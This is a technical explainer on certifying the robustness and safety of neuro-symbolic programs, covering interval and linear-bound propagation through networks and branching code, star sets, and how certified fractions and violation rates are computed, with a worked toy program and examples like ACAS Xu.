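# Certified robustness of learned neuro-symbolic programs under input perturbations

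## What is being certified?

A neuro-symbolic program combines trained neural networks with symbolic code or logical rules. The networks pass their outputs to the symbolic part, or the symbolic part calls them. Typically a network does the task that nobody can write down as an algorithm, such as spotting a red traffic light in a camera image, and ordinary code does the rest. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez et al., 2026) allows the symbolic part to be any computer program, including a tool that a language model calls.

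Certifying the robustness of a learned neuro-symbolic program means proving that it keeps its answer, or stays safe, for every input in some bounded set. Proof is needed because neural networks have a well-known weakness: small changes to an input can change the output completely. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle, which can miss a stop sign that has been slightly vandalised. Proving a network fully correct is unrealistic because nobody has a mathematical definition of, for example, recognising a cat, so researchers try to prove narrower properties. In Albarghouthi's terms, robustness means that small changes to the input do not change the output, and safety means that the program never reaches a bad state.

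### Where the network sits

In the simplest case, code branches on a network's output. Yang and Chaudhuri (2022) wrote one such program, which steers an aircraft, for the experiments in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*. A network produces four scores, the code picks the largest, and the plane then cruises, turns left, flies straight or turns right. The scores vary smoothly with the input, but a tiny change in one of them can send the program into a different block of code and change everything computed afterwards.

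The aircraft program repeats this choice 15 times and moves two planes at each step, so it is also a controller in a loop with its environment, where the network's output at one moment helps determine its input at the next. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) writes such a system as W(S(N)), where a network N sits inside conventional software S, which sits inside a model W of the physical world. Its running example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time, the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25, and the network adjusts the car's velocity from the current and previous sensor readings. The property to prove is that the car never leaves the road, which does not refer to the network.

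Logical rules can also take the outputs of networks as their inputs. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) give two networks the same dashcam image. One detects red lights and cars in front, and the other selects between accelerating and braking. Two rules apply to these outputs. The first is that the vehicle must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and the second is that it must do exactly one of braking and accelerating. The system outputs the probability that both rules hold. Manginas and colleagues count an image as robust if that probability stays above 0.5 for every slightly altered version of the image.

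Even a program with no branches or rules has some code around the network. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, writes the general case as s(u ∘ f ∘ e). The function e turns things in the world into numbers, for instance by resizing an image or normalising a sensor reading. The network f maps those numbers to other numbers, u turns the result back into something meaningful, and s is the symbolic program that uses it. She separates the property of f from the property of the whole program, because people want to trust the whole.

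### Why a proof about the network is not enough

ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft to prevent collisions, illustrates the gap between the two properties. Researchers compressed its table of advisories by a factor of 1000 into 45 neural networks, which became a standard benchmark for verification. A typical property in that benchmark is roughly that the network commands a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Checking it requires reasoning about one run of one network.

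Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether the aircraft collide. They made the problem easy for the system by assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They still found near mid-air collisions, usually in under a minute of computing. A near mid-air collision here means less than 500 feet of horizontal separation with no vertical separation. In one, the network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was flying too slowly for the turn to help. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back.

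The slow aircraft is the more instructive case. The network commanded a turn, as the network-level property requires, but the two aircraft still collided because avoiding a collision also depends on their speed and the rate of turn, which are outside the network. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* extends this point to deployed systems in general.

The 2026 study concludes that a model's robustness is not enough to establish the system's robustness, because failures also start in data, preprocessing, other software components and deployment.

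Proofs about the network are still useful, provided that someone also proves that the network's properties guarantee the desired behavior of the whole system. For the crosswind car, Daggitt and colleagues start from the requirement that the car stay on the road and derive a condition on the network alone. Whenever the current and previous readings are both within 3.25 of zero, the network's output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous one, must be strictly between -1.25 and 1.25. A separate proof shows that any controller meeting this condition keeps the car on the road.

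### A program small enough to check by hand

Yang and Chaudhuri illustrate their method with a program of a few lines:

```
x lies in [-5, 5]
y := NN(x)
if y ≤ 1:
    z := x + 10
else:
    z := x - 5
assert z ≤ 1
```

The last line is the safety property. A run is safe if the final value of z is at most 1. In the original, the network is left to be trained. Fixing it as NN(x) = 0.4x makes every step easy to follow and gives y the range [-2, 2], which Yang and Chaudhuri also assume in their worked example.

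| x | y = 0.4x | Branch | z | z ≤ 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -5 | -2 | x + 10 | 5 | no |
| 0 | 0 | x + 10 | 10 | no |
| 2.5 | 1 | x + 10 | 12.5 | no |
| 2.6 | 1.04 | x - 5 | -2.4 | yes |
| 5 | 2 | x - 5 | 0 | yes |

The program switches branches at x = 2.5. Inputs up to and including 2.5 give a z between 5 and 12.5, which violates the assertion. Inputs above 2.5 give a z between -2.5 and 0, which satisfies it. The safe inputs therefore cover 2.5 of the interval's length of 10, so the true safe share is 25%.

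There is nothing wrong with this network by the usual standard. Komendantskaya's formula calls a network f robust around a point x̂ if

‖x̂ - x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) - f(x)‖ ≤ δ

for every x, where ε and δ are small constants. The network 0.4x meets this at every point with δ = 0.4ε, so its output moves less than its input does. Yet the program fails on three quarters of its inputs, and z drops by almost 15 between x = 2.5 and x = 2.6. A useless network that returned 2 whatever its input would make the program safe everywhere, because every run would then take the second branch.

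### Certificates, and methods that produce them

A perturbation set is the bounded set of inputs that a guarantee must cover. For an image, it might contain every image that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel. The University of Pennsylvania lecture slides *Verifying Robustness* (2024) use a picture of a car with ε = 8/255. For a controller, the set is usually a range of starting states, such as the room temperatures from 60 to 64 degrees at which Yang and Chaudhuri start a neural thermostat. Such a range is only loosely a "perturbation", but it plays the same role in a proof.

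A certificate is a proof that a property holds for every input in a perturbation set. A failed attack does not prove this, because the search may have missed a violation. When Bak and Tran ran random simulations of ACAS Xu with the aircraft closing vertically, batches of 1.5 million runs found 0.07 collisions on average, so most batches found none even though collisions were possible.

A method is sound if it never certifies a perturbation set that contains a violation. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every safe perturbation set. In the small program, a sound method must never certify [0, 4], which contains violations, and a complete method must eventually certify [3, 5], which contains none. Neither property is enough alone, because a method that certifies nothing is sound and a method that certifies everything is complete.

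Guaranteeing both soundness and completeness takes a lot of computation. Manginas and colleagues describe solver-based methods, which translate the exact problem into constraints for a general-purpose solver, as sound and complete but impractical for large, deep networks. Relaxation, which replaces an exact set of values with a larger, simpler set, takes less computation. A common example is interval propagation, which carries a lower and an upper bound through every step of the program. Relaxation is sound because a property that holds on the larger set also holds on the smaller set inside it. It is not complete, because the larger set may contain violations that no real input can produce.

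When an incomplete method fails to certify a set, the set may be unsafe or the bounds may be too loose, and the failure alone does not show which. The annual competition for neural network verifiers treats this as a separate outcome. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct proof or a correct counterexample scores 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" scores nothing, and a wrong result loses 150 points, which cancels out 15 correct ones. The organisers generally don't know the right verdicts in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it.

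### A ball around each input, or a whole range of starts

Much of the work on image classifiers aims at a separate guarantee for each test input. If the classifier labels an input x correctly, the goal is to prove that it gives the same label to every x′ in a ball of radius ε around x. These guarantees depend on which inputs are in the test set, and they don't cover inputs outside the balls.

Work on controllers more often aims to guarantee that no run starting anywhere in a given set of states becomes unsafe. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines this guarantee using reachable states, which are all the states the system can be in at a given moment after starting in that set. The system is safe over a time horizon if no unsafe state is reachable within it. This requires no labelled test inputs, but someone has to specify which states are unsafe.

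The value of a guarantee depends heavily on the length of time it covers. Yang and Chaudhuri analyze their thermostat over a run of 20 steps. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a network doses an antibiotic, the drug's concentration never exceeds the safe limit, however many doses follow. This claim is much stronger in time, but it holds for a deliberately simplified model that treats the patient's body as a single volume.

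The small program shows that the two guarantees can give very different results. Suppose its "answer" is the branch it takes. Around x = 0 with ε = 1, every input from -1 to 1 takes the same branch, so the answer is stable, but every one of those runs violates the assertion. Around x = 3 with the same ε, the answer changes at 2.5, so there is no robustness to certify. Of these three cases, the two guarantees agree only around x = 4, where every input in [3, 5] takes the second branch and ends safely. Because a per-input guarantee can preserve a wrong answer, the definition starts from inputs that the program gets right.

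The range [-5, 5] contains violations, so no certificate can cover all of it, but part of it can still be certified. Bak and Tran took this approach with ACAS Xu after the proof for all speeds failed. They restricted the aircraft that ACAS Xu controls to speeds between 1000 and 1200 feet per second and obtained a proof in about 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. The proof applies to a version of the system that rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before running the networks, and Bak and Tran state that safety of the rounded version does not imply safety of the original. In the small program, the corresponding step is to restrict inputs to values above 2.5, and no sound method can certify any input outside that range.

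## How are bounds carried through code that branches?

Interval propagation lets a verifier cover every input above 2.5 in a single run of the small program by using bounds in place of numbers. The verifier could not run the program on each input separately, because there are infinitely many. Propagating bounds is straightforward inside a neural network but harder at an if statement, where some inputs in the set may satisfy the condition and others may not.

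### Bounds inside the network

Yang and Chaudhuri store a box as a centre c and a deviation e. Both are vectors with one entry per variable, and the box contains every x whose entries lie between c_i - e_i and c_i + e_i. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix M, and its rule is

(c, e) → (Mc, |M|e)

where |M| holds the absolute values of M's entries.

The rule is sound because any point in the box can be written as c + d, where |d_j| ≤ e_j for every j. The layer maps that point to Mc + Md. Entry i of Md is the sum of the terms M_ij d_j, each at most |M_ij| e_j in size, so the sum is at most entry i of |M|e in size. Adding a bias shifts the centre but does not change the deviation. Convolutions are linear, so the same rule applies to them.

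ReLU turns negative values into zero, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Neither ever decreases as its input grows. If x lies between l and u, then ReLU(x) lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u), so evaluating the function at the two endpoints is enough:

new centre = (ReLU(c + e) + ReLU(c - e)) / 2

new deviation = (ReLU(c + e) - ReLU(c - e)) / 2

For example, the interval [-1, 2] has centre 0.5 and deviation 1.5. ReLU sends its endpoints to 0 and 2, so the new centre and deviation are both 1. The sigmoid's rule has the same form.

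Each rule gives a box that contains everything the previous box can lead to, so the last box contains every output the network can give. This assumes exact arithmetic. On a real computer, a strict tool also has to round its bounds outwards. Computing the boxes takes about as much work as running the network twice. Similar rules for sums and products carry bounds through arithmetic circuits, the graphs that compute the probability of a logical formula.

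### Cutting the box at a guard

In the University of Pennsylvania slides, a neural network is a straight-line program, meaning one without loops, and it applies the same operations to every input. An if statement applies different operations to different inputs. Yang and Chaudhuri handle it as follows:

1. Compare each guard, which is the condition for entering a branch, with the current bounds. If no point in the box can satisfy the guard, drop that branch.
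2. For each remaining branch, cut the box down to the part that satisfies the guard.
3. Apply the branch's instructions to the cut box, using the interval rules.
4. Repeat at the next branch.

The boxes along one path form a symbolic trajectory, which covers every run that takes that path. The next bounds are U#(G ∧ V), where V is the current bounds, G is the guard and U# is the interval version of the branch's instructions.

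In the small program, x starts in [-5, 5] and the network's output y is in [-2, 2]. Both guards are possible, so there are two symbolic trajectories.

| | Path with y ≤ 1 | Path with y > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y after the cut | [-2, 1] | (1, 2] |
| x after the cut | [-5, 5] | [-5, 5] |
| Instruction | z := x + 10 | z := x - 5 |
| Bounds on z | [5, 15] | [-10, 0] |
| Is z ≤ 1 throughout? | no | yes |

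This certifies every run that takes the y > 1 path. The other path has a lower bound of 5, so every run that takes it violates the assertion, and a tighter method could not certify that path either.

The bounds on z are still wider than necessary. With the network 0.4x, the true ranges of z are 5 to 12.5 on one path and -2.5 to 0 on the other. The guard narrowed the range of y but left x at [-5, 5], because a box does not record that y is 0.4x. So the box for the y ≤ 1 path includes x = 5 together with y = -2, a combination that no run produces.

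Guards on longer expressions lose information in the same way. A guard such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 cuts a box diagonally, and the remaining region is not a box. Yang and Chaudhuri first assign the expression to a new variable and then cut that variable's interval. This takes little computation, but x₁ and x₂ keep their old bounds.

A verifier can instead join the two paths after the if statement, replacing their results with the smallest interval that covers both. Here the join of [5, 15] and [-10, 0] is [-10, 15]. The join is sound and leaves only one box to carry through the rest of the program. But the joined interval fails the assertion, so the proof for the y > 1 path is lost. The interval also contains the values between 0 and 5, which neither branch can produce. Yang and Chaudhuri's main baseline, DIFFAI+, joins at every branch, while their own method follows paths separately. This choice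 also affects which gradients are available for training.

Splitting the input can make the guards easier to decide. If the verifier splits [-5, 5] at 2.5, each piece takes only one branch, and the bounds on z match the true ranges. Nobody knows the right place to split in advance, so Yang and Chaudhuri cut the starting range into many equal boxes when they evaluate a trained program. They use 10,000 boxes for most of their programs and 160,000 for a cart that balances a pole. Their certified fraction is the share of the resulting trajectories that they prove safe.

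### Why loops make it worse

Intervals can lose precision even in code without branches. The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) equals the absolute value of x, so its true range on [-1, 1] is [0, 1]. The interval rules put each of the two terms in [0, 1] and their sum in [0, 2]. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 in one term and -1 in the other.

Splitting the input at 0 recovers the true range. On [-1, 0], ReLU(x) is zero and ReLU(-x) is in [0, 1]. On [0, 1] the two terms swap, so both halves give [0, 1]. Splitting the input into three equal pieces also works, although neither cut is at 0, because the middle piece, from -1/3 to 1/3, gives only [0, 2/3].

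A loop feeds the box from one pass into the next, so the overestimate accumulates. Suppose x starts in [-1, 1], a network computes the correction u = -0.5x, and the code sets x := x + u. Each pass halves x, so after 20 passes it is within a millionth of zero. Interval propagation puts u in [-0.5, 0.5] and the new x in [-1.5, 1.5], because the box allows x = 1 together with u = 0.5, even though the network outputs u = -0.5 when x = 1. The bounds grow by half on every pass and reach about ±3,325 after 20, even though x itself converges to zero.

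The same error can block proofs about loops that run for an unknown number of passes. The usual technique for these loops is to find a loop invariant, a condition that holds when the loop starts and that every pass preserves (University of Pennsylvania slides). In the example, "x is in [-1, 1]" is an invariant, since one pass takes that interval to [-0.5, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic cannot confirm this because its bound after one pass is [-1.5, 1.5], which does not fit inside [-1, 1].

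Following every path separately avoids the loss of precision from joins, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of iterations. Yang and Chaudhuri's thermostat chooses between two branches in each of 20 iterations, which allows 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. With 40 iterations there would be 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion.

In practice the guard test rules out many of these paths, and a small starting box may straddle few guards. But the two problems make each other worse. Looser bounds make the boxes straddle more guards, so the verifier has to follow branches that no real run takes. During training, Yang and Chaudhuri sample 50 trajectories from each starting box instead of following all of them. They note that the sample can miss an unsafe path with a very small probability, so their final evaluation does not rely on it.

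### Recording how values depend on each other

Most of these errors arise because a box stores each variable's range but not how the variables move together. A zonotope stores some of that information by writing every variable as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which ranges over [-1, 1]. In the feedback loop, x is ε and u is -0.5ε, so their sum is exactly 0.5ε, and the bounds are still exact after 20 passes. Linear operations lose no precision in this form, but ReLU does because its graph has a bend.

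Linear bounds are a related idea. Each neuron gets a lower and an upper bound that are themselves linear functions of other neurons. CROWN and DeepPoly are the best-known methods of this kind. Suppose the input h of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is h, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0, so neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is "unstable". Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give its bounds in a form equivalent to

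αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h - l) / (u - l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line between the two ends of the graph.

For ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) on [-1, 1], the upper bounds on the two terms are (x + 1)/2 and (1 - x)/2, which add up to 1, the true maximum. The lower bounds, with slopes α₁ and α₂, add up to (α₁ - α₂)x. If the slopes are equal, this sum is 0, the true minimum. If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, the sum is x, which can be as low as -1 and is worse than the plain interval bound. Every choice of slopes is sound, so a tool can search for the best one. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, does this by gradient ascent, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

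In a deeper network, the method works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron in the output's bound with that neuron's linear bound, layer by layer, until only the inputs are left. To bound the output from above, it uses a neuron's upper bound where the coefficient is positive and its lower bound where the coefficient is negative.

Part of Kwiatkowska and Zhang's running example shows that linear bounds can be tighter than intervals without being exact. Two neurons compute z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ - x₂), where both inputs range over [-1, 1], and the next layer computes z₁ + 3z₂. Interval arithmetic puts z₁ and z₂ in [0, 2], so the sum is at most 8. The linear upper bounds on z₁ and z₂ are (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and (x₁ - x₂)/2 + 1. Together they bound the sum by 2x₁ - x₂ + 4, which is at most 7. The true maximum is 6, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = -1.

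### What the extra precision costs

Intervals need two numbers per neuron. Linear bounds also need coefficients, potentially one for every pair of neurons in the network, although most are zero. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) concludes that no sound method is best in general, since polyhedra are often more precise but computationally demanding, while intervals scale better but give looser bounds.

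Better software has made it practical to compute bounds for considerably larger networks. The auto_LiRPA library, on which α,β-CROWN is built, runs linear bounds on graphics processors for convolutional, recurrent and Transformer networks. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, speed up the analysis by precomputing everything that depends only on a network's architecture and reusing it for different weights and input boxes. Their tool, Scepter, completes DeepPoly's analysis on the image classifier VGG-16, which has 13.6 million neurons, although completing the analysis does not guarantee a proof of robustness. The largest network that any competing DeepPoly tool completed in their tests had about 968,000 neurons.

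The speed also helps with input splitting, where a tool analyses the same network repeatedly on smaller boxes. With a limit of 25 seconds per problem, Scepter proved 68 properties on which auto_LiRPA timed out under the same splitting procedure.

If linear bounds are too loose, a verifier can also use branch and bound, which splits an unstable ReLU into two cases, one where its input is negative and one where it is positive, and bounds each case separately. In the 2026 competition's regular track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties with branch and bound or with bounds alone, and found violations of another 1,182.

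Neuron splitting recreates the path problem inside the network. In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) note that a poor choice of which neuron to split first can lead to exponentially many sub-problems, and they train a reinforcement-learning system to choose better. The proposer of one of the competition's benchmarks ran α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, on 60,000 robustness problems drawn from six image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, it timed out on 2,994 of them, or about 5%, and on 14% of the problems from one classifier.

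### Tools that handle switches and physical systems

Nearly all of this progress concerns single networks, and the standard tools can still fail when a program switches between two networks. Ladner and colleagues' report includes a benchmark based on learned database indexes, in which one network's prediction determines which network runs next. Its proposers describe this switch as inconvenient or unsupported for verification, so they trained one larger network to replace the whole structure. In another benchmark, a small neural network approximates the flight dynamics of a quadrotor, so that the verifier has to handle only ReLUs. A certificate obtained this way applies only to the replacement, as with Bak and Tran's rounded version of ACAS Xu.

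Any single pair of linear bounds on the small program's z over [-5, 5] has to cover both sides of the drop at x = 2.5. So even with linear bounds, the verifier must split at the guard and use a representation that stays accurate after the split.

Star sets have this property. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set as all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + ... + α_m v_m, subject to Pα ≤ q

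where c is a fixed point, the v's are fixed directions, and P and q impose linear constraints on the coefficients α. A zonotope is the special case in which each coefficient simply ranges over [-1, 1]. A linear guard becomes one more constraint. In the small program with the network 0.4x, x is 5α and y is 2α, with α in [-1, 1]. The guard y ≤ 1 adds the constraint α ≤ 0.5. Since z is 5α + 10 on that path, its bounds are [5, 12.5]. On the other path α is above 0.5 and z is 5α - 5, which gives -2.5 to 0. Both results are exact, and the verifier did not have to split the input.

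This example is easy because the network is linear. With ReLUs, the time for an exact star-set analysis grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. NNV, the tool Tumlin and colleagues develop, therefore also offers approximate versions. Finding the range of a variable in a star set means solving a linear program, which takes far longer than reading the endpoints of an interval.

Better sets can let a tool certify much more. Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV on a digit classifier whose weights, rather than inputs, were uncertain, as happens when someone compresses a network to fewer bits. When the weights of one layer were uncertain by 0.2%, NNV certified 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method certified 13.

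NNV also analyzes networks that control physical systems. It starts from a set of possible states, computes the set of commands the network could output, passes both sets through the system's equations of motion, and repeats this for every control step. The equations can be linear or nonlinear, and can form a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between sets of equations when a guard holds. A separate annual competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for such systems (*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025).

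In these systems the network is often not the main source of error. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that runs branch and bound over the whole loop using auto_LiRPA. At each step it either splits a neuron or tightens the bounds on the physical dynamics, whichever scores higher. On the ARCH-COMP benchmarks it never split a neuron. In the initial analysis of a simulated unicycle, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable. Those controllers are small, so the result may not carry over to networks that read camera images. Such networks also take more computation to analyze. CLIPPER's image-based experiments took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, while the standard benchmarks ran on one workstation.

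*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists scalability among the field's current challenges. When sound analysis is infeasible, NNV can sample inputs and use conformal inference, a statistical method, to estimate a set that contains the output with a chosen probability. The computation needed depends only on how long the network takes to run, so this works for almost any architecture. But the estimated set can leave out rare outputs, so it is not a certificate.

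For the largest models, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting the language or vision model behind an explicit symbolic interface instead of verifying it directly, and concentrating the proofs on the parts whose correct behavior people can specify. A monitor would hand control to a verified backup controller when it detects a violation.

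## What is the certified fraction a fraction of, and how is it computed?

A verifier gives one verdict for each set it checks. For the small program on [-5, 5], that verdict can only be a failure, even though a quarter of the inputs are safe. Researchers therefore check many smaller sets and report the percentage they could certify. This can be a percentage of the input space, the program's paths or a set of test inputs.

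For a share of the input space, the verifier cuts the input range X into boxes B₁, ..., B_n that meet only at their edges, and adds up the ones it can certify:

certified volume = (sum of vol(B_i) over all certified boxes) / vol(X)

Here vol means length for one input variable, area for two, and so on. If the boxes are all the same size, the certified fraction is the number of certified boxes divided by n.

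Yang and Chaudhuri report a share of paths, which they call the provably safe portion:

provably safe portion = (symbolic trajectories proved safe) / (all symbolic trajectories)

Work on classifiers usually reports a share of N test inputs:

certified accuracy = (test inputs proved to keep the correct answer) / N

### Counting boxes and counting paths

The same procedure yields both the certified volume and the provably safe portion:

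1. Split the starting range into boxes.
2. Propagate each box with the interval rules, keeping the paths separate.
3. Test the assertion against the bounds of each trajectory.
4. Certify a box if all of its trajectories are safe.
5. Count the certified boxes and divide by the number of boxes, or count the safe trajectories and divide by the number of trajectories.

Here is the result for the small program, with the network 0.4x and ten boxes of width 1:

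| Box for x | Bounds on y | Trajectories | Bounds on z | Safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven boxes from [-5, -4] to [1, 2] | at most 0.8 | 7 | all between 5 and 12 | 0 |
| [2, 3] | [0.8, 1.2] | 2 | [12, 13] and [-3, -2] | 1 |
| [3, 4] | [1.2, 1.6] | 1 | [-2, -1] | 1 |
| [4, 5] | [1.6, 2] | 1 | [-1, 0] | 1 |

The verifier certifies 2 of 10 boxes, so the certified volume is 20%. It proves 3 of 11 trajectories safe, which is 27%. The true safe share is 25%, so the trajectory percentage overstates it even though every proof is correct.

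If the method is sound, the certified volume can't exceed the volume of the safe region, because every point in a certified box is safe and the boxes don't overlap. The path count has no such guarantee because it gives every trajectory the same weight. The safe trajectory from [2, 3] covers only the half of the box above 2.5, but it counts as much as the trajectory that covers all of [3, 4].

The path count can also err in the other direction, and it depends on how the code is written. Suppose the program reads a second input w, between -1 and 1, and the y > 1 branch contains an if statement on the sign of w whose two sides both compute x - 5. This statement doesn't change what the program does. But if the verifier splits only x, each of the three safe trajectories becomes two, and the portion rises to 6 out of 14, or 43%. If a similar redundant statement is in the y ≤ 1 branch instead, the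 unsafe trajectories double and the portion falls to 3 out of 19, or 16%. The certified volume is 20% in both cases.

Weighting the trajectories helps but does not restore the guarantee. During training, Yang and Chaudhuri give each branch a probability equal to the share of the current box that satisfies its guard. In the box [2, 3], y ranges over [0.8, 1.2]. Half of that interval is above 1, so the safe trajectory gets a weight of 0.5. The weighted total is 2.5 boxes out of ten, which matches the true 25% only because the network is a straight line. A different network with the same bounds on y could exceed 1 only in the last tenth of the box, but the safe trajectory would still get a weight of 0.5.

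### What Yang and Chaudhuri's evaluation counts

Yang and Chaudhuri do not say whether their final analysis follows each path separately or joins the paths after every branch, so it is unclear whether the problem affects published numbers.

If it joins the paths, each box has exactly one trajectory. In the example, the box [2, 3] would then end with z in [-3, 13] and fail, and the provably safe portion would be the certified volume, 20%. If it keeps the paths separate, the provably safe portion is a path count, like the 27% above, and could exceed the true safe share.

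Some evidence suggests that the evaluator joins paths. Yang and Chaudhuri call it an abstract interpreter and cite the same 1977 work for it as for the join operation in their baseline, DIFFAI+. Their appendix also uses "symbolic trajectory" for the single joined path that DIFFAI+ produces from each box. But the appendix describes joining only for the training of DIFFAI+, and their code's documentation explains how to set the number of boxes without mentioning joins. Since it remains unclear whether the evaluator joins paths, it is more cautious to read a provably safe portion as a share of trajectories, without assuming that the same share of starting states is safe.

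A portion of exactly 1 means the same thing either way, since all trajectories are safe only if all boxes are. The two readings also tend to converge as the boxes shrink, because a box that straddles no guard has one trajectory whether or not the analysis joins paths. The small program shows how quickly this can happen:

| Equal boxes | Certified boxes | Safe trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1 (0%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
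| 10 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 3 of 11 (27.3%) |
| 50 | 12 of 50 (24%) | 13 of 51 (25.5%) |
| 250 | 62 of 250 (24.8%) | 63 of 251 (25.1%) |

A program with a loop may need far more boxes than this.

### The price of smaller boxes

Splitting boxes into smaller ones never lowers the certified volume, because the interval bounds on part of a box are at least as tight as the bounds on the whole box. The number of boxes limits how finely they can be split, since dividing each of k input variables into N intervals gives N^k boxes to analyze.

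For their thermostat, Yang and Chaudhuri divide a single input, the starting temperature, into 10,000 boxes, each 0.0004 degrees wide. Their cart and pole has four state variables, so even 20 intervals per variable make 20⁴ = 160,000 boxes. Using 10,000 intervals per variable, as for the thermostat, would make 10¹⁶ boxes.

A verifier can save work by splitting only the boxes it has not yet decided. Suppose a program has one input and a single boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and the verifier's bounds are tight enough to decide every box the boundary does not cross. Each round of halving then leaves one undecided box, so ten rounds locate the boundary as precisely as a grid of 1,024 equal boxes would, with only 21 boxes analyzed. With more variables, the boundary becomes a curve or surface that crosses many boxes, roughly N^(k-1) of an N^k grid if it is smooth. For the cart and pole,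 that would be several thousand boxes instead of 160,000, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Counting the unsafe inputs exactly

Selective splitting gives an exact answer if the verifier for each box is sound and complete. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the violation rate as the number of inputs that violate a property divided by the number of inputs in the range. Its algorithm checks each box for violations and for safe points. If a box contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and checks each half the same way. Otherwise, the whole box is either safe or unsafe. At the end, the algorithm adds up the sizes of the unsafe boxes.

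The small program needs two cuts. The first, at 0, splits the mixed box [-5, 5] into [-5, 0], which is unsafe throughout, and [0, 5], which is mixed. The second, at 2.5, separates the unsafe half of [0, 5] from the safe half. The violation rate is therefore exactly 75%. Most boundaries don't fall on a cut, and a diagonal one never lines up with box edges. Marzari and colleagues therefore assume a finite grid of inputs, in principle as fine as the computer's number format. In their example, a tiny network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and should never output a negative number. On a grid with steps of 0.01, 8,951 of the 10,201 points violate this, a rate of 87.7%.

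Marzari and colleagues prove that this counting problem is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that ask how many solutions exist. Even deciding whether a single violation exists is NP-complete. They report that the exact algorithm is impractical even for moderately large networks.

Their alternative, CountingProVe, counts violating inputs exactly in a small part of the range and scales the result up. It first tries the exact count with a time limit. If time runs out, it samples some violating inputs, cuts the range at their median along one variable, picks one of the two parts at random, and tries again there. Once a count succeeds after s cuts, the method multiplies it by 2^s. The estimate is correct on average because each violating input has probability one half of being in the part kept at each cut, and the factor of 2 per cut compensates for this.

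A single estimate can still be far too high, so CountingProVe divides it by a further factor 2^β and keeps the smallest result of t repetitions. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 2^β times its average with probability at most 2^-β. The final figure is too high only if all t results are too high, which has probability at most 2^(-βt). With β = 1 and ten repetitions, this probability is less than one in a thousand.

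The method gives a probable lower bound on the violation rate, and so a probable upper bound on the safe share. Showing that a program is mostly safe requires a lower bound on the safe share. One can get this by running the method with the safe and unsafe outputs swapped, or by overestimating the unsafe region. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an earlier tool, ProVe, that takes the second approach and reports the size of the overestimated region as the violation rate. Subtracting that rate from 1 gives a lower bound on the safe share, as the certified volume does.

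### Finding the safe inputs from the output side

In the ten-box example, the box [2, 3] contributed nothing to the certified volume, although half of it is safe. To count that half, the verifier must compute which inputs make the network output more than 1. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that produce them. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the term "backward analysis" for methods that compute preimages, because these methods start from the output.

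Exact preimages are impractical to compute for large networks because the ReLUs can divide the input space into a number of regions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and each region needs its own calculation. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead computes an under-approximation, a region that lies entirely inside the preimage, from the same linear bounds that other verifiers use. If a linear function of the input is a lower bound on the network's output, then the output is at least 0 wherever the linear function is at least 0. The inputs where the linear function is at least 0 form a polytope, a region with flat sides.

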